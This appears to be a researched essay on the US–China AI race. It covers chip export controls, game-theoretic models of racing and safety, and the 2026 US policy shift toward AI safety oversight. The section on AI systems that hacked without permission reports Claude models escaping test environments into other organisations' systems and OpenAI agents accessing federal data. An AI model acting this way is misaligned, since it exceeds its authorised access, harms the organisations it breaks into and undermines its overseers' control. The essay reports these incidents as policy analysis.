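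Beliefs about AGI strongly affect which policy looks sensible. If AGI will arrive in three years and decide the contest with China, chips sold to China today could help train the models that matter, and Nvidia's market share in 2035 would be irrelevant. If the contest lasts for decades and AGI never settles it, a ban on chip sales would slow Chinese companies for some years, but it would also give China's chip-makers a large protected market, and they might eventually compete with Nvidia everywhere. Even then, someone who doubts AGI is coming soon may want to deny China chips for military reasons.

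Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks that export controls on chips have worked in the short term by making it harder for Chinese companies to train large models. But he also thinks they have pushed China to try to reproduce almost the entire global chip industry at home, which no country has done before. Chinese companies are linking large numbers of weaker chips together and designing models that need less computing power. Chan doubts that Chinese chips will ever match Nvidia's one for one, but they might be good enough to run AI on a large scale.

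Chinese dependence on American chips is also harder to create than Sacks suggests. A Chinese company can buy Nvidia's chips this year while Huawei improves its own, and the Chinese government has good reason to encourage both. Dependence would give the United States power only while China had no substitute and the United States was prepared to stop selling. Threatening to stop would give Chinese buyers another reason to find other suppliers.

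### American chip decisions up to December 2026

The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chip-making equipment in October 2022. In its last days in office, it added a rule limiting access to American AI technology in countries around the world. The Wire China says a wish to secure a lead in AGI reportedly helped motivate both measures.

Trump's administration was less consistent. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. In May it announced that it would drop Biden's worldwide rule, and that summer it reversed the H20 decision. In December Trump allowed approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip. Fortune's *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* reports that the sales carried a 25% fee. According to Kahl, the administration believed that selling "good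 enough" chips would earn money and strengthen American standards without endangering America's lead. A government that thought reaching AGI first meant winning permanently would have had little reason to take that risk.

Some members of the president's party objected. MoFo Tech's *AI Trends for 2026* describes Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that would have required Congress to review licences for selling advanced chips to China. John Moolenaar, chair of the House's China committee, wrote to the commerce secretary about claims that the Chinese army had obtained American AI chips through a Chinese company.

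In July 2026 Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's annual defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). It was one of three export control measures aimed at China that Congress was adding to the bill. China objected (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Democrats also wanted tougher controls. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, senators including Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren held a news conference to press Trump (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026).

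The administration tightened its own controls on 16 November 2026. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced chip could still rent time on one in another country. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department responded by restricting sales to independent data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and requiring licences for five more countries. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), quoting the Wall Street Journal, names the five as Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. The rule took effect three days later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

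*After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* (Combs, 2026) reports that the rule followed a scandal at Nvidia and the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The rule may therefore not mean that the administration had changed its mind about the race. Huang had been a leading advocate of selling chips abroad, and the Wall Street Journal treated the rule as a sign that the affair was influencing policy. The Journal also called the rule "long-awaited", so the scandal may have affected its timing more than its contents.

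Congress was close to going further. Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the three export control measures to the final defence bill. They would stop Nvidia from selling China Blackwell-class chips, which are one generation newer than the H200, for at least 18 months. Washington was still allowing H200 sales case by case. Together, these decisions form a compromise that lets China buy some good American chips but not the newest ones, and makes it harder for China to rent the newest ones abroad. This compromise suits a long competition better than a short race to AGI.

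### One race, several or none

Kahl and Jim Mitre of RAND argue that the United States is in at least five AI races with China:

- The race to innovate, including the race to AGI. American companies have a narrow lead, and Chinese models are only months behind.
- The race to use AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. America's slow procurement is a handicap, while China's government can order civilian companies to work with the military.
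- The race to use AI throughout the economy while managing the disruption. America is strong in software, but China leads in installing industrial robots.
- The race to supply the world's chips, data centres and standards. American investors favour wealthy countries, so China has an opening to sell cheaper systems in Africa, Asia and Latin America.
- The race to the bottom, in which both countries cut corners on safety. Kahl and Mitre want the United States to avoid this one.

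A policy can help in one of these races and do harm in another, which is easy to miss when they are treated as a single race. Strict export controls, which Kahl and Mitre support, may protect the lead in innovation but leave foreign markets to Chinese suppliers. Releasing models faster may help in the first race and make the last one worse.

In his Foreign Affairs essay *The Myth of the AI Race*, Kahl predicts that neither the United States nor China will win outright. American companies might lead in the most advanced models while Chinese companies lead in robots, factories and cheap AI for the rest of the world, a result he calls "asymmetric" bipolarity. He worries that selling H200 chips to China will help bring this about. He writes that the best American and Chinese models already differ only marginally for many everyday uses.

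This picture depends on progress staying fairly gradual. With recursive self-improvement, the race to innovate might decide most of the other races. Kahl and Mitre doubt that being first would be decisive, because advanced models are becoming more widely available. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a similar argument in January 2026. Its author accepts that superintelligence is possible but expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely behind American ones, and points out that America could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb either.

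Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, co-wrote a 2018 paper on the dangers of the race narrative. In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke argue that the race to AGI is real but is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it. They say China's leaders have not made AGI a national target and care more about using AI to improve the economy. On this view, Washington has mistaken a commercial race in California for a race between countries.

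In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote from his paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh says it is "plausible" that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. He disagrees with people like Leopold Aschenbrenner mainly about whether China is trying to reach AGI first. The Lowy Institute's author, by contrast, thinks that Chinese companies are close behind American ones and doubts that the first to reach AGI would win. Both criticisms could be right, since Chinese companies can stay close behind without their government racing to AGI.

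### What the critics concede

Critics of the idea of an AI race still accept that the United States and China are in some kind of contest. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke call the rivalry inevitable for now, and Graylin, who thinks Washington has misdiagnosed the race, agrees the competition is real. Chan rejects the idea of a single race but still wants America to keep its lead in cyber capabilities. He told Brookings it would be bad for the United States if China were the first to have a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos and could test it on American defences.

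A rival's intentions can also change faster than a country can respond. Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, wrote that the situation could look very different "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party mobilised for AGI. Power plants and chip factories take years to build, so a government that waited for proof of such a change might start building too late. This argument is the best reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh because it holds even if he is right about China's present aims.

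The possibility that China will race to AGI later justifies some race policies much better than others. Protecting AI laboratories from theft, expanding the electricity grid and repairing vulnerable software would all be useful even if China never raced. Abolishing safety rules now, in case China races later, is harder to defend, because a government can suspend a rule much faster than it can build a power station. Washington might also get some warning. According to Transformer, a serious state-led attempt at AGI would require Beijing to pool China's scattered computing power, which it had shown no sign of doing by May 2026. The Action Plan had already directed American intelligence agencies to monitor foreign frontier AI projects.

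## How believing in a race can start one

If China pooled its computing power to build AGI, many American officials would conclude that they had been right that there was a race. But China might have done it because the United States was racing, in which case the American belief in a race would have helped to create one.

### The security dilemma

This is an example of the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to feel safer make another feel threatened, and its response leaves both less safe. With AI, it could happen like this:

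1. American officials believe that China is racing to AGI. They speed up data centres and stop selling China advanced chips, and they regard all this as defensive.
2. Chinese officials see a rival building something that might one day overwhelm their defences, while denying them the means to match it. They also hear the Trump administration talk of "global AI dominance", a phrase Rendall and colleagues quote.
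3. Chinese officials decide that they can't risk coming second, and start a secret national programme to build AGI.
4. American officials find out about the programme, take it as proof of what they believed at the start, and speed up again.

Both countries now spend more and have less time to test what they build, and neither is safer. The belief in a race was false at the first step but had become true by the fourth, so people in Washington have little reason to notice the original mistake.

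In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack and when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Analysts disagree about whether AI will favour attackers, but it clearly makes the two kinds of preparation hard to tell apart, because a model that finds flaws in software can help either to repair or to exploit them. Officials also can't count AI as they count missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise, so each side can easily overestimate the other.

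Even slight suspicion may start an arms race. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, the economists Baliga and Sjöström (2004) studied leaders who nearly all want peace but can't be sure about one another. Suppose that 2% of leaders would arm whatever happened, and another 3% are nervous enough to arm against a 2% risk. The chance of facing an armed rival is now 5%, so some slightly calmer leaders arm too, and so on. If leaders' attitudes vary enough for this to continue, everyone arms, although almost nobody wanted to.

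Baliga and Sjöström also found that talking can prevent this, even when nothing forces leaders to keep their word. If leaders who are determined to arm are rare enough, talks can reduce the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero. Peaceful messages carry some information even though every leader wants the rival to disarm and so has a reason to sound peaceful. This is because some moderately tough leaders mainly want to match whatever the rival does. They gain more from knowing the rival's plans than from calming the rival, so they are willing to sound aggressive.

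A promise to limit arms can still be a lie. In 1935 Hitler agreed to limit Germany's navy to 35% of the size of Britain's, but he had no intention of respecting the treaty.

### How far ahead a leader thinks it is

A false belief can also make an existing race more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, present a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. It uses three quantities:

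- Capability (c) is how good a team is at building AI.
- Safety (s) is how careful the team is, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. It is also the probability that the team's AI works as intended, so the chance of disaster is 1 − s.
- Enmity (e) is how bad a team thinks a rival's success would be. At 0, the team doesn't care who wins. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

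Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its level of precaution (c − s), and the team with the highest score wins. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, and a disaster at 0.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows the other's capability. How careful can the leader afford to be? That depends on what the follower would do. To win, the follower must reduce its own safety to just below s − gap, where s is the leader's safety and the gap is the leader's advantage in capability. The follower would then succeed with a probability of almost s − gap, and its expected payoff would be the same number, because success is worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

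s(1 − e) ≥ s − gap, which simplifies to s ≤ gap/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses s = gap/e, or complete safety if the gap is at least as large as e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

For example, if enmity is 0.5 and the gap is 0.3, the leader can choose safety of up to 0.6 before the follower gains by overtaking it. Safety of 0.6 means a 40% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.8, the follower could win with safety just under 0.5. Winning would be worth almost 0.5 to the follower, more than the 0.4 it would get by letting the leader win.

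Now suppose the leader wrongly believes that the gap is only 0.1. It chooses safety of 0.2, and the chance of disaster doubles to 80%, even though the follower is no closer than before. American politicians made a similar mistake about Soviet missiles in the late 1950s. Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams know the true gap, so the example of the mistaken leader extends their model.

The opposite mistake does less harm in this example. A leader who believes the gap is 0.5 chooses complete safety, and a follower who knows the true gap overtakes it with safety just under 0.7. The leader loses the race, but the chance of disaster is only about 30%. The leader's expected payoff is about 0.35, compared with 0.2 if it had underestimated the gap.

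Enmity matters as much as the gap. If enmity rises from 0.5 to 1 while the gap stays at 0.3, the leader in the race can maintain safety of only 0.3. Politicians who say both that China is close behind and that a Chinese victory would be a catastrophe therefore add to the danger in two ways.

In the model, both teams have the same enmity, but in the derivation the follower's enmity limits the leader's safety. If the United States is ahead, how cautious it can be depends on how much Beijing fears an American victory. American threats to dominate China could increase that fear and so leave the United States less able to be cautious.

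The formula also supports part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument for racing. According to Rendall and colleagues, he wrote that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to make AI safe. In the example, widening the gap from 0.3 to 0.4 raises the level of safety the leader can maintain from 0.6 to 0.8. But if the effort to get further ahead frightens China and raises its enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, that level falls to 0.5. The leader in the model also wants to be safe, whereas a real government might use its lead for something else.

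Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that accurate information can be dangerous too. Suppose that enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows even its own capability, but averages 67% if both teams know both capabilities. The risk is higher because the teams are often close in capability, and a leading team that knows this takes fewer precautions. But keeping capabilities secret to avoid this would make it harder for the teams to trust each other and reach an agreement.

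### Two countries deciding whether to race

The teams in that model are already racing, but countries can choose not to. Suppose two countries each decide whether to race to AGI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 6 points. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 4, because they have spent heavily and neither is far ahead. Racing can also cause a catastrophe, which leaves both with −10.

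The table gives each country's expected payoff for two estimates of the danger. With low danger, the chance of catastrophe is 5% if one country races and 10% if both do. With high danger, the chances are 30% and 40%.

| What the other country does | Your choice | Low danger | High danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Hold back | 6 | 6 |
| Holds back | Race | 9 | 4 |
| Races | Hold back | −0.5 | −3 |
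| Races | Race | 2.6 | −1.6 |

For example, a country that races alone when the danger is low has a 95% chance of a payoff of 10 and a 5% chance of a payoff of −10, so its expected payoff is 9.

When the danger is low, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and expect 2.6 each, although they could have had 6 each if both had held back. This is known as a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back does little to prevent this, because each country would gain by breaking it.

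When the danger is high, each country prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither country gains by switching alone. Which one they end up with depends on what each expects the other to do. With these payoffs, a leader should hold back if he thinks there is more than about a 41% chance that his rival will.

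One game becomes the other when the chance of catastrophe from a single racer reaches 20%. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a more general rule for a similar game in which both sides get zero if nobody builds superintelligence. That game becomes a stag hunt at a 50% chance of catastrophe if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and at 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad.

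According to the post, this threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. The same is true in the table, but fear of losing still matters because it raises how much each country must trust its rival. If a country that falls behind gets −5 instead of 0, its leader has to be about 71% confident that the rival will hold back, rather than 41%.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, reaches similar conclusions with a different model. If both countries develop AGI carefully, each has a 50% chance of being first. If one speeds up, the careful country's chance falls to x. Being first is worth A, being second is worth B, and speeding up lowers both countries' payoffs by c. A country that speeds up alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if the gain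 is larger than the loss, and can cooperate if it is smaller. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, also finds that shared catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

### What doubt about AGI changes

A leader who doubts AGI will usually think that both the prize and the danger are smaller, and these two beliefs have opposite effects.

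A leader has less reason to race if he expects to gain less from winning. Suppose the danger is low, but he thinks racing alone would bring 6.5 instead of 10 because other countries would soon catch up. Allowing for the danger, he expects about 5.7 from racing alone, less than the 6 from mutual restraint. If he also thinks falling behind would leave his country with 5 instead of 0, he does best by holding back even if the rival races. This is close to the view that using AI well matters more than inventing it first.

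A leader who believes the danger is smaller has less reason to hold back. One who expects a prize of 10 but thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5%, when it is really 30%, will race whatever the rival does. Doubt about AGI is therefore most dangerous when leaders doubt the risks but not the rewards. President Trump, who dismissed the AI executives' warnings in September 2026, fits this description fairly well.

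One leader who thinks the danger is low is enough to start a race. Suppose Washington thinks the danger is low and Beijing thinks it is high. Washington races whatever Beijing does. Beijing would have held back alongside a cautious Washington, but now it expects a payoff of −1.6 from racing and −3 from holding back, so it races too. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks and rewards the same way, but acknowledge that different perceptions would change the countries' choices.

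Doubts about when AGI will arrive can also affect whether countries hold back. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose again in every round until one of them develops AGI. Meanwhile, both earn something from less advanced AI. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, these earnings matter more than the final prize, which makes restraint easier to sustain as long as careful development earns more in the meantime. It may not earn more if customers prefer whichever company releases its products first.

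Scepticism might also prevent a war. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That may lead them to underestimate the risk of losing control of it, but it also makes them less likely to attack a nuclear-armed rival to stop it from building superintelligence.

### The case against racing

*Against racing to AGI* begins by accepting most of what supporters of a race believe. AGI may be possible soon, it may let one country dominate the others, and a rival may be trying to build it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2, and holding back while the rival races 0. Then they make three changes:

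- They lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1, because racing increases the risk of catastrophe.
- They lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser.
- They raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation would reduce the risks further and might make war less likely.

The result is a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes, but the ranking depends heavily on the last change. Without that change, racing alone and mutual restraint would both be worth 3, so a country would lose nothing by racing if its rival held back, and would gain by racing if its rival raced too. The argument therefore requires cooperation to be both possible and valuable.

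The evidence for the extra danger is more persuasive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five ways advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, and making AI systems do what their designers intend would directly prevent only one. Someone could still misuse an obedient AGI, a frightened rival could start a war, a series of disruptions could overwhelm society, or people could gradually hand over power to machines. Preventing these outcomes requires laws and treaties, which take time. Racing also makes safety research less useful. Finding out that a system is dangerous achieves little if nobody is willing to stop building it, and if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI.

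A country that takes these risks may not keep its lead anyway, because a rival falling behind could steal its AI or sabotage its data centres. Security specialists rate AI companies' defences on a five-level scale. Defences at the top level can withstand a determined attack by a well-resourced state. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the companies at level two or three.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing from the racers' own assumptions that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. If both are true, a country about to lose the race has a strong reason to attack before its rival finishes. A leader who expects superintelligence to be decisive therefore can't consistently expect China to wait while America builds it.

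Rendall and colleagues describe in more detail how such a war might start. (Two of the three also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the papers are not independent.) Because AI is so hard to measure, both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win, and one might already have suffered a cyberattack without knowing it. Automating nuclear decisions has a precedent in the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system. Even if AI couldn't destroy a rival's nuclear forces, the fear that it could might make leaders quicker to fire.

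Their most practical suggestion is to share research on keeping AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns. Sharing research wouldn't require a treaty or inspectors, but governments would have to avoid revealing work that also makes AI more powerful.

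Sarah Kreps, however, argues in the collection published by Perry World House and RAND that accelerating AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable.

### Many companies, weak verification and determined rivals

The simplest objection to these models is that companies build AI, and governments don't directly decide how fast those companies work. Abraham and colleagues assume that each country guides its companies, and they list leaving out private firms as a limitation. Adding competitors generally raises the risk of disaster. With enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formula for fully informed teams gives an average disaster risk of 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Trust is also harder with more rivals. If four rivals decide independently, and each has an 80% chance of holding back, there is only a 41% chance that all four will.

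Governments can reduce this problem at home. A law that applied to every American company would let each one slow down without falling behind the others, and the Chinese government would have to trust one government instead of several companies. But an American president who believes in a race with China has a reason to reject such a law.

Verification is a harder problem. In a stag hunt, neither side wants to cheat if it is sure the other will cooperate, so *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* treats assurance as the main obstacle to an agreement. Inspectors can find large data centres fairly easily, but they might also learn secrets that a country wants to protect. Rendall and colleagues also expect that more efficient methods will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and then monitoring large data centres wouldn't be enough.

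Imperfect verification can still be enough. In the table's high-danger case, it only has to make each side more than about 41% confident that the other is holding back, or 71% if losing would be much worse. Even talks that produce no treaty might raise that confidence, which is one reason to take the US–China talks of 2026 seriously.

The hardest objection is that a rival may race no matter what anyone else does. *Against racing to AGI* takes no position on what a country should do if it is certain of this, but argues that such certainty is unrealistic and that holding back makes the rival less likely to race. That is a good answer for a government deciding whether to start a race, but it doesn't help one whose rival has already started and won't stop.

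In the table, such a government should race even when the danger is high, because it expects −1.6 if it races and −3 if it holds back. But that result depends on how much danger a second racer adds. If one racer creates a 30% chance of catastrophe and two create more than a 50% chance, holding back is better even against a determined rival. Nobody can measure these probabilities, so a leader who says a rival's racing leaves him no choice is relying on a guess about the danger.

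A government can also reduce the harm from falling behind. The resilience plan that Frelinger and Mueller propose includes ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. If such measures raised the value of holding back against a racing rival from 0 to 3, a country in the high-danger case would expect −0.9 from holding back and −1.6 from racing. Holding back would then be the better choice even if the country didn't trust its rival at all.

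Another proposal, from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is that states deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether this would help. Sabotage might delay progress, but it couldn't permanently stop researchers from finding better methods. If data centres became well enough protected against hackers and saboteurs, a state could carry out its threat only with missiles. It might then fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a superintelligence there.

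## How the US administration changed its language and policy in 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration began to treat advanced AI as dangerous, though it kept talking about an AI race. In 2025 David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, had called fears of AI overblown. By December 2026 the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for nearly three weeks, given AI companies a deadline for hiring outside safety auditors, and renamed AI "Super Intelligence".

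The new name might mean that President Trump now expects superintelligence, or it might just be promotion. The new policies could come from officials who fear specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, and have no view on AGI. The dates and the wording of the documents help show which explanation is right.

### Mythos and the June order

The change began with concern about AI models that can hack, a concern people can have without believing in AGI. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, led Kemba Walden to warn that the country was not ready. Even Sacks came to compare the model to a cyber weapon.

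In May, Trump postponed signing a White House executive order on these risks. He signed it on 2 June. Early drafts asked AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models 90 days before release. The final version asks for 30 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The delay may not have changed much else. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the text nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May.

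The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full text. The process is supposed to work like this:

1. The director of the National Security Agency, using classified tests, decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A company that is building a model can ask the government whether it qualifies.
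3. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners".
4. The company and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

Every step is voluntary for the company. The 30-day period comes before the partners get the model, so officials could see it well before its general release.

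Much of the rest of the order is about cyber defence. Trump gave agencies 30 days to prioritise protecting their own computer systems, and the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse through which officials and companies would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities were to get better security tools. In the words of the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order frames AI as both "a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector".

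The tests cover only hacking. A model that could help someone design a virus, or do AI research by itself, wouldn't qualify if it was mediocre at hacking. The order doesn't mention AGI, superintelligence or loss of control, and its section on crime is about people who use AI to break into computers, not AI systems that do so on their own. Trump had changed what he was willing to ask of companies, but he still talked about the race in the same way. He opened the order by crediting America's lead partly to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

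### Anthropic withdraws two models

Trump stated in the June order that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised compulsory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis of these events calls the result a licensing system in practice.

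The two steps are legally consistent because the June order left agencies' other powers, including export controls, unchanged. But a company that has watched officials take a competitor's best models off the market has a strong reason to ask before releasing its own, so the process is less voluntary than it looks. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a new Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

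The withdrawal conflicts with the simple version of the race argument, that nothing should slow American companies down. Anthropic went without its two best products for 19 days, about a fifth of America's lead if the lowest estimate, three months, is right. The company could continue its research, so the withdrawal probably reduced the lead by much less than that.

Officials may still have believed in a race. Governments use export controls to keep technology from foreigners, and officials would want to keep the best American models out of Chinese hands whether they believed in a race with a finish line or feared only hackers.

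### AI systems that hacked without permission

In June, officials were worried about people using AI to hack. From July, they also had to consider AI systems that broke into computers without authorisation. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, other companies reported incidents of their own. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems. Meta also disclosed an incident. In September, the government technology news site Nextgov reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website.

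These incidents made loss of control harder to dismiss as science fiction, but they can't explain the June order or the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, which both came earlier. In mid-September several heads of AI companies called for a slowdown, which Trump rejected. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, then told senators that Congress had about a year to act. Less than a week later, Trump gave AI a new name.

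### The speech at the United Nations

On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that American documents, "and hopefully the world's", would now call AI "super intelligence". Stan (2026), in *Trump tells the UN that AI is now ‘super intelligence’*, reports his reason, which was that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He claimed a large lead over China and promised to encourage the technology, not rein it in. He also said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins", which is his old slogan about AI with the new name in it. (Stan could find no official transcript, and credits this line to Fox News alone.)

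In the same speech, Trump said that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control artificial intelligence, according to Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). He used the name "artificial intelligence" in that sentence, although he wanted it changed to "Super Intelligence".

The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made the argument more fully at the UN Security Council. The law firm Wiley summarises his speech in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*. Kratsios argued that governments should avoid creating international bodies that could constrain innovation, but also described American work on testing models, coordinating cybersecurity and prosecuting harmful uses. The administration thus opposed international rules while expanding its own checks on AI.

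The rejection of global control is weak evidence of what Trump expects from AI. A president would reject it if he believed in a race with a finish line and thought global control might make him lose, but also if he saw AI mainly as a source of growth and global control as needless bureaucracy. Trump has also opposed international bodies on many other subjects.

Researchers already used "super intelligence" in a much narrower sense, and *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) describes the president's choice as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing technical term. Trump doesn't seem to have chosen it for its technical meaning. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and that "super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. *MIT Technology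 Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (Newsroom America, 2026) places the poll on X and lists the rejected options as "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence". In both accounts he polled his followers, which is a sensible way to choose a brand but doesn't show how capable AI has become.

### The order of 29 September

A week after the speech, Trump signed a second order, titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". Agencies must now use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. They must also "not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms in any setting the order covers, as quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). Trump set no deadline for the switch. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording.

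The legal definition did not change. "Super Intelligence" means what federal law already defined as artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". That includes spam filters and software that recommends films, so an agency can't use the term to single out the systems that researchers worry about most.

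*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes Trump's claim in the order that frontier systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". But he goes on to praise them for amplifying human ingenuity and helping Americans achieve what was previously impossible. This describes a very good tool, whereas people who expect superintelligence usually expect it to need much less help from human ingenuity, and many of them fear it for that reason.

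Potentially the most important instruction gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" for Congress, including any changes to the existing definition of AI. If Kratsios copied the existing definition, only the name would change. But if the new definition replaced the old one and covered only systems that outperform human experts, many federal programmes for ordinary AI would need new legal wording.

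It isn't clear whether he met the deadline. As of 6 December, there seem to have been no reports that he did. The order requires him to send the proposal to the president, not to publish it, so he may have delivered it privately.

### The company accord and its first deadline

On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed a voluntary safety accord with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino describes the four layers of control that companies building frontier models should have:

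- Internal controls, which monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both during training and after release. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from all the others.

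The companies also agreed to make sure that their models don't hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". The June order had no such provision. It dealt with people who use AI to attack computers, while the accord also covers AI that attacks computers when nobody wants it to. The obvious explanation for the difference is what happened between the order and the accord.

The accord created no new regulation. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters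 that the accord was only "a start". The accord mostly relies on companies to police themselves, which is a concern because, as the companies were making these promises, the New York Times was reporting that OpenAI's leaders had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

The government soon became more involved. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's research chief. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Hashim and colleagues report that by 4 December the Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The accord included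 a request for outside auditors but no deadline. It is still unclear what would happen to a company that missed the Force's deadline.

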